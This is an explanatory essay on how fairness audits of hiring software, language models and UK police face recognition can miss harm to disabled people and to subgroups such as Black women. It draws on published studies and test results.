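The loosest rule counts sixteen times as many people as the strictest, even though every row uses the same people's answers. These are raw counts from a worked example, so they do not estimate the national rate. The Washington Group does not treat any one share as the true figure. It suggests that a planner making public spaces accessible might use the loosest rule, while an agency paying benefits might use the strictest.

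Changing a survey's disability questions can have large practical effects. Since 2008, the American Community Survey has used its own six questions, which ask about "serious difficulty" and allow only yes or no (NCHS, 2021). In 2023 the Census Bureau proposed switching to the Washington Group's set. Disability organisations objected in a *Comment on the Census Bureaus Proposal* (2023) that the survey already missed more than 20 million disabled adults, and that the switch would cut the adult disability rate by roughly another 40 per cent, or about 15 million people. Advocates feared that the lower figures would affect federal funding and civil rights enforcement (Disability Scoop, *Census Bureau's Proposed Changes Threaten To Undercount People With Disabilities*, 2024). The bureau then kept its existing questions for the 2025 survey. Much of the dispute was about how much difficulty should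 count as a disability. Judging by the table, counting everyone with "some difficulty" would probably have raised the rate.

The Washington Group (2020) also tells survey staff never to use the word "disability" with respondents, because it means different things to different people, carries stigma in some cultures, and leads many people with real difficulties to answer "no". Its questions are meant to find people at risk of exclusion and check whether they work or go to school as often as everyone else. A yes-or-no variable can serve that purpose reasonably well if an analyst builds it from graded answers and reports the threshold. Employers skip those steps and use forms that ask applicants directly whether they have a disability.

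### What a fixed value leaves out

Two people recorded as disabled may have nothing in common that affects how well software works for them. Guo and colleagues considered which disabled people each main type of AI system might fail. In a video interview, a blind applicant may not face the camera at the expected angle, and Parkinson's disease may restrict an applicant's facial expressions. Software that infers emotion from tone of voice may misread an autistic applicant. The researchers offer many of these as hypotheses for others to test.

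Trewin explains why more data may not solve this. A machine learning system learns from common patterns, and its developers often discard unusual cases as noise. They can collect data from roughly equal numbers of men and women, but disability has too many kinds and degrees to balance in the same way.

The effects of a disability can also change within a day. Guo and colleagues note that fatigue and the timing of medication may affect how well software recognises a person's gestures. A system that works for Nadia at 9 a.m. could fail her at 4 p.m., even though her disability label in the dataset is the same.

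Even the survey definition of disability depends on a person's surroundings. The Washington Group asks about difficulty seeing "even if wearing glasses" because glasses are so common and effective that it treats them as part of the person. Without that phrase, the disability rate would be extremely high. Where almost nobody has glasses, it lets surveys drop the phrase. The same short-sighted woman could therefore count as disabled in one country's figures but not in another's.

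Many people also have good reason to hide a disability. Trewin cites a field experiment in which applicants who mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome in their cover letters received 26 per cent fewer positive responses from employers, although the disability was unlikely to affect their productivity. The ADA restricts what employers may ask applicants about disability, and disclosure on diversity forms is voluntary. The "no" group in an employer's data can therefore include disabled people who did not disclose. If the software disadvantages them too, their results lower the average for "not disabled" and make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

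### How a tool can pass an audit and still fail deaf applicants

Trewin imagines a job with 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, and software that picks 20 for interview. Statistical parity requires one disabled person on the shortlist, since 1 out of 50 and 19 out of 950 are both 2 per cent. Five of the disabled applicants use a screen reader or magnifier, which works badly with the online test. This slows their answers, and the software treats slow answers as a sign of low skill. The software can still achieve statistical parity by choosing one of the other 45 disabled applicants, while these five have no chance of an interview.

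The same thing can happen to deaf applicants. Guo and colleagues report that speech recognition has trouble with the accents of many deaf speakers. Suppose an employer scores automatic transcripts of recorded interviews, and 100 of its 1,000 applicants are disabled, including 10 who are deaf and speak with such an accent. The software shortlists 180 of the 900 non-disabled applicants and 20 of the 100 disabled ones. Both rates are 20 per cent, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the transcripts of the 10 deaf applicants are gibberish, the shortlist may include none of them.

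An auditor who looked at the deaf applicants separately would see that none of the ten got through, but she could not be sure what that meant. Even if each had a fair 20 per cent chance, all ten would be rejected about one time in ten. In Trewin's example, the five people with screen readers or magnifiers could expect only a tenth of a place between them, so it would be normal for none to be selected. Reading a few transcripts would expose the fault much faster than comparing selection rates.

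Trewin also considers "individual fairness", which requires similar outcomes for people who are similar in ways relevant to the job. An auditor can test this by comparing outcomes for equally skilled applicants, without knowing who is disabled. But the auditor needs a measure of skill that disability does not distort. Test scores that depend on speed would underrate some disabled applicants, so the audit would repeat the bias it is meant to detect.

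Parity in selection rates also does not show whether an employer accommodated disabled applicants. The ADA can require an employer to treat a disabled applicant differently, for example by giving her more time or an interpreter. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021) argues that disability needs its own approach to fairness because the law treats it so differently from other protected traits. New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software do not cover disability.

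Selection rates would not capture some of the complaints disabled people have about AI hiring interviews. *Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups and interviews with 19 disabled people. Participants felt that these systems favoured normative characteristics, gave them too little information, intruded on their privacy and reduced their control. The sample is too small to show how common these experiences are, but a disabled applicant could have all of them and still get the job.

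### The case against relying on fairness tests

Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, argue that a system can pass a fairness test while the underlying injustice remains. Their first example is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces and movements. Its developers train it on children who already have a diagnosis, and gender and racial biases in who gets diagnosed are well documented, so the software may miss girls and children of colour. A fairness auditor would ask for more varied training data.

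Even if the developers collected those data and the error rates became equal, Bennett and Keyes would still object, because the software strengthens the medical profession's power to decide who counts as autistic and gives even less weight to what autistic people say about themselves. A diagnosis can also expose a child to harmful behavioural therapies. Error rates cannot show whether a diagnosis helped the child, because they only measure how often the software disagrees with the diagnosis.

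They also discuss software that describes the surroundings to blind people. Object recognition works worse on household items from poorer and non-Western homes, and better data could fix this. But they worry that helping blind users will become an excuse for surveillance technology, and that people will trust the software over a blind person's own judgement. Their concern about surveillance is more speculative, since they give no example of this happening. They warn more broadly that fairness work usually deals with one identity at a time, so it may mainly help disabled people who are otherwise privileged.

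One objection is that exclusion stays invisible if nobody collects data on it. Trewin makes this point about hiring, where an auditor without disability data will struggle to detect systematic discrimination. Technologists are not the only people who want this data, since the organisations that opposed the census change also wanted more disabled people counted. Guo and colleagues call for public test datasets, but ask whether gathering disability data in one place could harm people and whether some people with intellectual disabilities can give informed consent.

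Bennett and Keyes accept that fairness is better than doing nothing, so the two positions are closer than their language suggests. Testing can show that an employer's software fails deaf applicants, though it cannot settle whether the employer should be scoring people's voices at all. Their argument is persuasive on that second question, but it is not a reason to leave the failure unmeasured.

### Disability, race, gender and caste in language models

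Several recent hiring experiments with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, combine disability with other labels. Kamruzzaman and Kim gave five small models three candidates with the same name, race, gender and qualifications. One declared a disability, one declared none, and one preferred not to answer. Across 16 occupations, all five models chose the candidate who declared no disability more often than either of the others. Two of them, Llama and Mistral, chose the candidate who didn't answer more often than the disabled one, while GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate who didn't answer least often.

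When both candidates were disabled and differed only in gender, the models mostly chose the woman. The effect of race varied by model. Gemma favoured Hispanic candidates when the profiles did not mention disability and white candidates when they did, while GPT-4o-mini and Mistral shifted towards Black candidates. Because the candidates were otherwise identical, the models had little except the labels to base a choice on, so the experiment shows the direction of their preferences but probably exaggerates the effect on a real shortlist.

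*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) used a more realistic design. The researchers wrote résumés for 177 occupations, with eight versions of each to cover every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each of 29 models then made 70,800 choices between two candidates whose qualifications also differed. In the 20 models that had alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms, women were 13 per cent more likely to be chosen than comparable men. Black candidates had an 8 per cent advantage over white ones, and disabled candidates had a 6 per cent disadvantage compared with non-disabled ones. Human employers in earlier experiments gave disabled applicants 41 per cent fewer positive responses, so the models were considerably less biased on this measure.

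In ten comparisons of a model before and after alignment training, the disability penalty more than doubled. The researchers looked for a cause in the safety training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully open data. Examples that advocated equality for disabled people were 40 per cent rarer than equivalent examples about race. This is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not test it by changing the data and retraining a model.

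Wang and colleagues also found no significant extra effect from combining any two labels. Their estimates imply that a disabled Black woman had about 14 per cent better odds than an equally qualified white man without a disability, while a disabled white man had about 6 per cent worse odds. When the effects add up like this, a single-axis audit would describe the disability penalty fairly well for everyone.

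*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a study of the language that models use about job candidates, reached a different conclusion. The researchers had six models write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate. The candidate could be blind, be autistic or have cerebral palsy, and some profiles also specified gender, nationality or caste. The castes were Brahmin, historically a high-status group, and Dalit, a group that Indian society long confined to stigmatised work. The researchers checked a GPT-5 model against human annotations, then used it to label eight kinds of harm, such as treating candidates as childlike or valuing them mainly for diversity.

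At least one harm appeared in 99.7 per cent of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3 per cent when the profile gave no identity. Three of the harms, including tokenism, rose by 10 to 51 per cent on average when the disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste, compared with 6 per cent for men and Brahmins. Widely used toxicity filters flagged none of the conversations.

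Phutane and colleagues conclude that the harms compound rather than add up, but their design cannot show this. They had no profiles of women or Dalits without a disability, so they could not separate the effect of caste or gender alone from that of the combination. The five harms specific to disability were also close to their maximum before the researchers added another label. Some of the categories are debatable. For example, the study counts an unrequested offer of assistive technology as a harm, although a disabled employee might welcome it.

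The two studies are compatible because Kamruzzaman and Kim measured choices, while Phutane and colleagues measured language. In Kamruzzaman and Kim's experiment, Mistral chose a disabled Black woman for a job partly because a "female perspective" would enhance diversity. Phutane and colleagues would probably have recorded that explanation as tokenism, even though the choice favored her.

Phutane and colleagues also found that the stereotypes differed by disability. The models tended to describe blind candidates as possibly unable to manage without special technology, and autistic candidates as extraordinarily focused. Wang and colleagues' résumés stated only that a candidate reported a disability, so the 6 per cent average would not have shown whether the models would penalise blind programmers heavily and favour autistic ones.

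## How averages over one attribute hide harm to a subgroup

Like the average disability penalty, the marginal rates in a single-axis audit can hide large differences within a group. The group's make-up partly determines how large those differences can be.

### What a marginal rate rules out

Let w be the share of women among the Black people in the data. The marginal rate for Black people is then a weighted average:

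rate(Black) = w × rate(Black women) + (1 − w) × rate(Black men)

An auditor who measures selection rates calculates w from all applicants. For false positive rates, she calculates it only from the people the system should not flag, because only they are counted in the denominator.

Suppose she knows rate(Black) and w but has no separate figure for Black women. Their rate is highest when Black men's rate is 0 and lowest when it is 1. Putting those two values into the formula gives

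[rate(Black) − (1 − w)] ÷ w ≤ rate(Black women) ≤ rate(Black) ÷ w

A lower limit below 0 or an upper limit above 1 rules nothing out.

Suppose software that looks for benefit fraud wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest Black claimants. If a quarter of those honest claimants are women, the software could be wrongly flagging as many as 40 per cent of the women, if it wrongly flags no men. If nine-tenths are women, their rate can't be more than about 11 per cent. The smaller a subgroup's share of the group, the higher its error rate can be for the same overall rate.

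When the outcome is favourable, the lower limit on a subgroup's rate matters more. If half of a lender's Black applicants are women and it approves 90 per cent of Black applicants overall, it must have approved at least 80 per cent of the women. If it approves only 40 per cent overall, it may have approved no women at all.

### A hiring process that passes both tests

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer, which selects 417 of them.

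| Applicants | Selected | Applied | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 160 | 400 | 40.0% |
| White women | 135 | 300 | 45.0% |
| Black men | 96 | 200 | 48.0% |
| Black women | 26 | 100 | 26.0% |
| All men | 256 | 600 | 42.7% |
| All women | 161 | 400 | 40.3% |
| All white applicants | 295 | 700 | 42.1% |
| All Black applicants | 122 | 300 | 40.7% |

The impact ratio is 0.94 for sex and 0.96 for race, so the employer easily passes the four-fifths rule on both. But Black women are selected at only 0.54 times the rate of Black men, the group with the highest rate. Two-thirds of the Black applicants are men, and their 48 per cent selection rate raises the average for Black applicants to 40.7 per cent. Three-quarters of the women are white, and their 45 per cent selection rate similarly raises the average for women.

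An auditor who had only the last four rows could not work out how Black women had fared, even if she knew how many people in each subgroup had applied. The employer might have selected none of the 100 Black women, along with 122 Black men, 161 white women and 134 white men. Or it might have selected all 100 Black women, 22 Black men, 61 white women and 234 white men. The four marginal rates would be the same in both cases, and a single-axis audit of this employer could not rule out any selection rate for Black women from 0 to 100 per cent.

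### Fairness gerrymandering

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. They note that fairness gerrymandering can happen by design or by accident.

An extreme case is a classifier that accepts all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people. The impact ratio is a perfect 1 on each attribute, even though the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man. Switching to another measure may not reveal the harm. If half the people in each subgroup deserve a positive result, the false positive rate is also 50 per cent for each sex and each race.

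Averages over one attribute can hide gaps between subgroups. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)*, give an example with 680 records and two protected attributes, each with two values. Two of the four combinations contain 100 people each, of whom 90 per cent had the favourable outcome. The other two contain 240 people each, of whom 75 per cent did. An auditor who checks either attribute alone finds 270 favourable outcomes out of 340 in both groups, or 79 per cent. A system trained on these records could produce equal rates on each attribute and still learn the 15-point gap between the combinations.

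Ceragioli and Primiero note that a program that internally uses neither race nor sex cannot be using their combination. An auditor who sees only its outputs has no such assurance, since equal outputs across races and across sexes do not imply equal outputs across combinations of the two. Ceragioli and Primiero also point out that someone who chooses which attributes to test can choose ones that conceal a gap.

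### The Communities and Crime experiment

Kearns and colleagues tested whether gerrymandering happens when engineers train a model in the ordinary way, and not only in invented tables. They used Communities and Crime, a public dataset that combines the 1990 census, a police survey and FBI crime figures for 1,994 American communities. Their model predicted whether a community was among the 30 per cent with the most violent crime, so a false positive was a community wrongly labelled as high-crime.

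Kearns and colleagues chose 18 protected attributes, nearly all of them about race, including the percentage of residents in each of several racial groups, the average income of each group and the racial make-up of the police force. They split the communities into two groups on each attribute, giving 36 groups. In the first version of the paper, from November 2017, they trained a model to equalise false positive rates across these groups, and every gap was below 3 percentage points. A second program then searched combinations of the attributes for a group the model treated differently. It found one, containing about two-thirds of the data, whose false positive rate was 26 percentage points above the overall rate. The researchers described this as a 61 per cent increase.

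The size of the violation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If 26 points is a 61 per cent increase, the overall false positive rate was about 43 per cent. About 70 per cent of the communities were not high-crime, so the model would have wrongly flagged roughly 30 per cent of all communities. Labelling every community low-crime would have produced no more errors than that. Without fairness constraints, the model's error was only about 11 per cent, so either the constraints made it much less accurate or one of the figures is wrong.

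The group the search found is also quite unlike "Black women". The program gave each of the 18 attributes a weight and selected the communities whose weighted total fell on one side of a cutoff. Gender was not among the attributes, and the records describe places rather than people. The experiment is evidence that gerrymandering can arise without anyone intending it, but it does not directly measure how often Black women are the ones harmed.

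*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, strengthens the evidence for the general finding. On four datasets, it compared training that equalised false positive rates on single attributes with training that equalised them across many combinations of attributes.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Did parity on single attributes carry over to combinations? |
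|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18, mostly about race | No |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4: race, income, age, gender | Very nearly |
| Adult (income) | 2,021 | 3: age, race, gender | No |
| Student | 396 | 5, including age and gender | No |

Gerrymandering can be a problem even when there are few protected attributes. The Adult dataset has only three and still showed a large gap, so Kearns and colleagues reject the number of attributes as an explanation for the Law School result. On every dataset except Student, training to reduce the gaps on single attributes also reduced the gaps between combinations, though by less than training on the combinations did. These results come from the same records that the models learned from, so gaps among new people could be larger or smaller.

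In the follow-up, when Kearns and colleagues looked only at the percentages of white and Black residents, the unconstrained Communities and Crime model made more false alarms about communities with many white residents and relatively few Black ones. Their search looks for large differences in either direction, so an auditor still has to check who is in the group before deciding what kind of injustice, if any, the gap shows.

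### Additive and interaction effects

If being a woman lowers the selection rate by the same amount for Black and white applicants, the effects of race and sex are additive. If the amount depends on the applicant's race, the effects interact. Averages over one attribute can hide either kind of harm.

Suppose an employer selects 50 per cent of white men, 40 per cent of white women, 45 per cent of Black men and 35 per cent of Black women. The selection rate is 10 points lower for women than for men of the same race, and 5 points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants of the same sex. Black women's rate is 15 points below white men's, the sum of the two gaps. If the applicants are 200 white men, 300 white women, 180 Black men and 20 Black women, the employer selects 44 per cent of white applicants and 44 per cent of Black applicants. A test that compares selection rates by race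 alone would therefore show parity, even though Black applicants do worse than white applicants of the same sex.

The race penalty disappears because most Black applicants are men and most white applicants are women, so the sex penalty lowers the white selection rate more. With a few more Black men in the pool, Black applicants would appear to do better than white ones, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The employer also passes the sex test, with an impact ratio of 0.83, but a Black woman's chance of selection is 0.7 times a white man's.

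At the employer with 1,000 applicants, race and gender interacted. White men's selection rate was 40 per cent. The rate was 5 points higher for white women and 8 points higher for Black men, so adding the two effects would predict 53 per cent for Black women. Their actual rate was 26 per cent, 27 points lower. Neither being Black nor being a woman was a disadvantage on its own, so the harm to Black women was not the sum of two separate harms.

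A company might hire men of any race for its warehouse but only white women for its reception desk. It would then have jobs for Black men and white women but none for Black women. General Motors had a similar gap before 1964.

A combined harm can also be smaller than the sum of the separate harms. Suppose an employer favours white men, selecting 50 per cent of them and 30 per cent of everyone else. White women and Black men each face a 20-point penalty relative to white men. Adding the two penalties would predict a selection rate of 10 per cent for Black women, but their rate is 30 per cent because the employer treats everyone except white men the same.

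Whether an auditor finds an interaction between race and gender can depend on whether they compare selection rates using differences or ratios. Suppose an employer selects 50 per cent of white men, 40 per cent of white women, 40 per cent of Black men and 32 per cent of Black women. The rates for white women and Black men are each 10 points below the rate for white men, so adding the two gaps predicts 30 per cent for Black women. Their actual rate is 2 points higher, which the auditor would count as an interaction. With ratios, the auditor would find no interaction, because the rates for white women and Black men are each 0.8 times the rate for white men, and 0.8 × 0.8 × 50 is 32.

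A report of "no interaction" between race and sex is weak evidence against an intersectional account of discrimination. In Crenshaw's traffic analogy, Black women can be harmed by two practices combined or by treatment aimed at them in particular. An additive pattern fits the first and an interaction fits the second, but the rates alone are not enough to determine what the employer did.

### When single-axis parity does limit subgroup gaps

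Under some conditions, an auditor can infer the worst gap between subgroups from the single-attribute rates. Molina and Loiseau (2022) worked out those conditions in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*. They measure the gap between two groups as the logarithm of the ratio of their rates, so multiplying ratios corresponds to adding gaps.

For a single outcome, such as selection for a job, the worst impact ratio between any two subgroups is the product of the worst ratios for each attribute if two conditions hold. The protected attributes must be unrelated among the applicants, so that, for example, women make up the same share of Black and white applicants. They must also be unrelated among the people selected.

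The employer who selected 50, 40, 40 and 32 per cent meets both conditions if equal numbers of people apply from each subgroup. The impact ratio is 0.8 for both sex and race, which just passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio between Black women and white men is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which fails. With ten attributes, each at 0.95 and so well above the threshold, the worst ratio would be about 0.6. Even in these favourable conditions, passing every single-axis test limits the harm to subgroups but does not ensure that they pass too.

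Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet the conditions. The employer with 1,000 applicants met neither, because the share of women differed by race both among applicants (43 per cent of white applicants and 33 per cent of Black applicants) and among the people selected (46 and 21 per cent). Multiplying the two single-attribute ratios would give a worst ratio of 0.91, but the true figure is 0.54.

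Averages over one attribute can hide gaps between subgroups even when the attributes are unrelated in the population. Molina and Loiseau give an example with four subgroups of equal size, two with a 75 per cent chance of the favourable outcome and two with a 25 per cent chance. Every group defined by a single attribute still averages 50 per cent.

Ceragioli and Primiero suggest using knowledge of causes to establish independence. Suppose a system gives a married or divorced 27-year-old who is not white a 60 per cent chance of a loan. If the system is fair on gender, learning that the applicant is a woman should leave the figure at 60. Under their rule for when this holds, gender and the loan decision must not directly cause one another, and what the auditor already knows about the applicant must block every indirect causal path between them. The auditor then doesn't have to count outcomes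 for every combination of attributes, but the result is only as reliable as the auditor's causal assumptions, and people may well disagree about some of these, such as how gender affects income.

For data that do not meet their conditions, Molina and Loiseau proved a looser limit:

largest gap ≤ sum of single-attribute gaps + (2√2 × s) ÷ √δ

Here s measures how far the data are from meeting the two conditions, and δ is the share of comparisons between subgroups that the auditor is willing to exclude from the limit. In the paper's experiments δ is 0.1, which multiplies s by almost nine, so even moderate dependence between attributes makes the limit very loose. Because comparisons are drawn in proportion to the size of each subgroup, the excluded tenth could also contain every comparison involving a subgroup of only a few per cent, leaving that minority outside the limit.

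Molina and Loiseau had more success when they dropped the second term and estimated the largest gap by adding up the single-attribute gaps. They trained a model to predict poverty from the records of about 2.5 million people in the 1990 US census and tried 12 sets of eight protected attributes. On average, the estimate was reasonably close to the true largest gap. With small samples, it improved when they merged closely related attributes into one wherever they had enough data.

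This is consistent with the results of Kearns and colleagues. Modest gaps on each of eight attributes can add up to a large one, so a subgroup's gap can be large even when the estimate of it is accurate. Molina and Loiseau also generated artificial data with ten randomly linked attributes, in which the single-attribute gaps nearly cancelled out. The estimate was then close to zero whatever the true gap, and an auditor who relied on it would have found almost nothing wrong.

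## What tests of face recognition found about Black women

Researchers who test face software can measure harm to Black women more directly than the gerrymandering experiment by Kearns and colleagues did, because that experiment dealt with communities rather than individual people. They can run one program on photographs of many different people and count its mistakes.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They first examined two collections of faces that researchers used to test such software, and found that 79.6 per cent of the people in one and 86.2 per cent in the other had lighter skin. With so few darker-skinned women in either collection, a program's average score could hide a high error rate for them.

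Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new collection, balanced by gender and skin type, and compared four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women most often, with error rates of up to 34.7 per cent, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent, so the worst result for darker-skinned women was closer to chance than to the result for lighter-skinned men.

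The study sorted faces by skin type, not race. It used the Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology, which divides skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. Hanna and colleagues list skin colour as one of several distinct ways to measure race, and it suits face software because a camera records how dark someone's skin looks but not her ancestry. But a dark-skinned woman from southern India and a Nigerian woman could be in the same group, while a light-skinned Black woman could be in a different one. The finding about darker-skinned women therefore overlaps with a finding about Black women but is not the same.

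These figures are for software from 2018 or earlier that sorted faces into categories. Police use face recognition to identify people, which is a different task.

### How the British police search works

Suppose a shop's camera films a thief whom nobody recognises. An officer can upload a still, called a probe image, to the UK's Police National Database. Software compares it with about 19 million custody images (photographs police took of people they had detained), gives each one a similarity score and returns a list of the closest matches. A trained operator checks the list by eye and passes any likely match to an investigator, who must look for other evidence before acting. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

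The system can also apply a threshold, a minimum score a custody image needs to appear on the list. Raising the threshold removes wrong people from the list, but also some of the right ones.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a test of the software, which is made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, most of them from acting agencies and the rest from the police cadets. The photographs, which included selfies and pictures from phones and ordinary cameras, were generally of good quality. The database contained about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white).

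In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the volunteer, so the software should have found it. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of these searches. In another 3,914 searches, the database held no photograph of the volunteer, so the software should have returned nobody. The false positive rate in this test is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned at least one person.

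### Very different rates for Black women and Black men

The laboratory examined false positives at a threshold of 0.8, where differences between groups were easy to see, and correct matches at 0.9, where the software produced no false positives but missed more people it should have matched.

| Volunteers | Number | False positive rate at 0.8 | Standard error (points) | Correct matches at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
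| All women | 203 | 3.8% | 0.9 | 92.9% |
| All men | 198 | 1.5% | 0.5 | 90.8% |
| All Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 1.1 | 97.9% |
| All Black | 111 | 5.5% | 1.5 | 86.9% |
| All white | 168 | 0.04% | 0.04 | 91.3% |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.9 | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 2.2 | 99.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 2.6 | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.3 | 83.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 92.1% |
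| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 90.5% |

A single-axis audit would have detected a disparity here, since the rates differ by both gender and ethnicity, but it would not have shown clearly who was affected. The 5.5 per cent false positive rate for Black volunteers combines a rate of 9.9 per cent for Black women with one of 0.4 per cent for Black men. An auditor who saw only the first five rows might reasonably have worried about Black men, whose rate was lower than that of Asian volunteers of either sex.

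The rate for women is misleading in a similar way. White women and white men had almost the same rate. Asian men had a higher rate than Asian women, although that difference could easily be due to chance. When the groups are weighted by size, Asian and white women together have a rate of about 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for Asian and white men. The higher overall rate for women therefore comes from Black women.

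Race and gender also interact strongly. White women's rate is 0.1 points above white men's and Black men's is 0.4 points above, so adding the two gaps predicts 0.5 per cent for Black women, about a twentieth of their actual rate. The interaction appears with ratios as well as differences. At a threshold of 0.7, adding the gaps predicts 33 per cent for Black women and multiplying the ratios predicts 48 per cent, but their actual rate was 72 per cent. In Crenshaw's terms, this looks like harm to Black women specifically. The laboratory measured the gap but did not investigate its cause.

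The 9.9 per cent figure is imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women. Its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary with different volunteers, is 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 15 per cent. Even 5 per cent would be more than ten times the rate measured for Black men. Each volunteer appeared in about ten searches, and the standard error is roughly twice what it would be if those searches were independent. This suggests that the software repeatedly mismatched some of the women and rarely mismatched others.

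Press coverage put more emphasis on the comparison with white women. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that false positives were almost 100 times more frequent for Black women than for white women at certain settings. That ratio is much less certain than the gap itself. White volunteers accounted for about 1,600 of the searches, so their rate of 0.04 per cent probably reflects a single false match, and one more could have halved the ratio.

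The false positive rate also differed by age. It was 5.2 per cent for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 or over. Young Black women may therefore have had a rate well above 9.9 per cent, but the laboratory did not combine race, gender and age. Dividing 60 women into four age bands would have left about 15 in each.

At the stricter threshold of 0.9, Black men fared worst on a different measure. The software found them in 83.0 per cent of the searches where it should have, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 90.1 per cent for Black women. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. A missed match does not harm a suspect, who stays unidentified, but the Home Office says the police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people. Lower accuracy for Black men could then leave a family not knowing what happened to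 a relative.

### Who bears the risk

The labels in the table describe the people in the probe images. In a real case, that person is the unknown thief, and a false match does her no harm. It can harm someone whose custody image the software returns by mistake, because she may become a suspect in another person's crime. She may not even have a criminal record, as Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database included many people who had never been charged.

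To estimate who would be wrongly matched, the National Physical Laboratory counted the demographic labels of the wrong candidates. Most had the same labels as the person in the probe image, so searches for Black women mainly put other Black women at risk. Each of the six groups made up about a sixth of the database. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women were 37 per cent of the wrong people at the top of the list, and white men were 4 per cent.

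The police search for some of the six groups more often than others. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share of the wrong top candidates fell to 9 per cent and white men's rose to 29 per cent. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the probe images can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not mean that the algorithm's bias is unimportant. Black women accounted for only about 1 per cent of the arrests, and white men for 69 per cent, so Black women still appeared as wrong candidates far more often than their share of arrests would suggest. The test database probably explains part of this, because a sixth of its images were of Black women. If the national database has a smaller proportion, the software would be less likely to pick a Black woman by mistake.

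### People missing from the results

The volunteers described their own ethnicity and gender, so annotators did not have to guess from photographs. The laboratory defines gender as male, female "or another category", but its results have rows only for women and men, so they cannot show how the software performs on nonbinary people.

The sample included another 24 volunteers, 8 women and 16 men, listed as "Mixed and Other", but the results by ethnicity have no row for them. They probably count towards the rates for women, men and all volunteers. A British woman with Nadia's parents, one Black and one Egyptian, could easily belong to this group, and the results don't show how often the software mismatches people like her. A rate based on eight women would have been very uncertain, but the laboratory could have published it with its standard error, as it did for the others. The test database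 had no mixed category either, so it may have contained few people who looked like these volunteers.

The laboratory chose its three ethnic groups because they are the largest in the national population and in arrest records. Each group is still broad. "Black", for example, covers people of African and Caribbean descent, and Khan and Fu's classifiers agreed much less about Ethiopian faces than Gambian ones. The false positive rate of 9.9 per cent for Black women could be an average of quite different rates within that group.

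### The dispute over the threshold

The Home Office published the test in December 2025, but the police had known about the bias for over a year. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that an earlier review by the laboratory had found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the Council reversed its decision the following month.

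The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but said it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, Black women | False positive rate, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
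| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

On these photographs, 0.85 looks like an obvious compromise, because compared with 0.8 it cuts the false positive rate for Black women by almost nine-tenths and loses fewer than 2 per cent of the correct matches. But the police had a real argument against a higher threshold. Many of their images come from security cameras and are much worse than a volunteer's selfie, so the right person may get a low score, and a higher threshold would probably lose more correct matches than it did in the test. However, the fall from 56 to 14 per cent includes both useful leads and wrong people, so it does not measure how many offenders the police failed to find.

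The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office said that, at the police's setting, the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of the test searches where a correct match was possible. Judging by the table, that implies a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where Black women's false positive rate was at least 9.9 per cent. The Home Office said of the same results that the software was more likely to include "some demographic groups" wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

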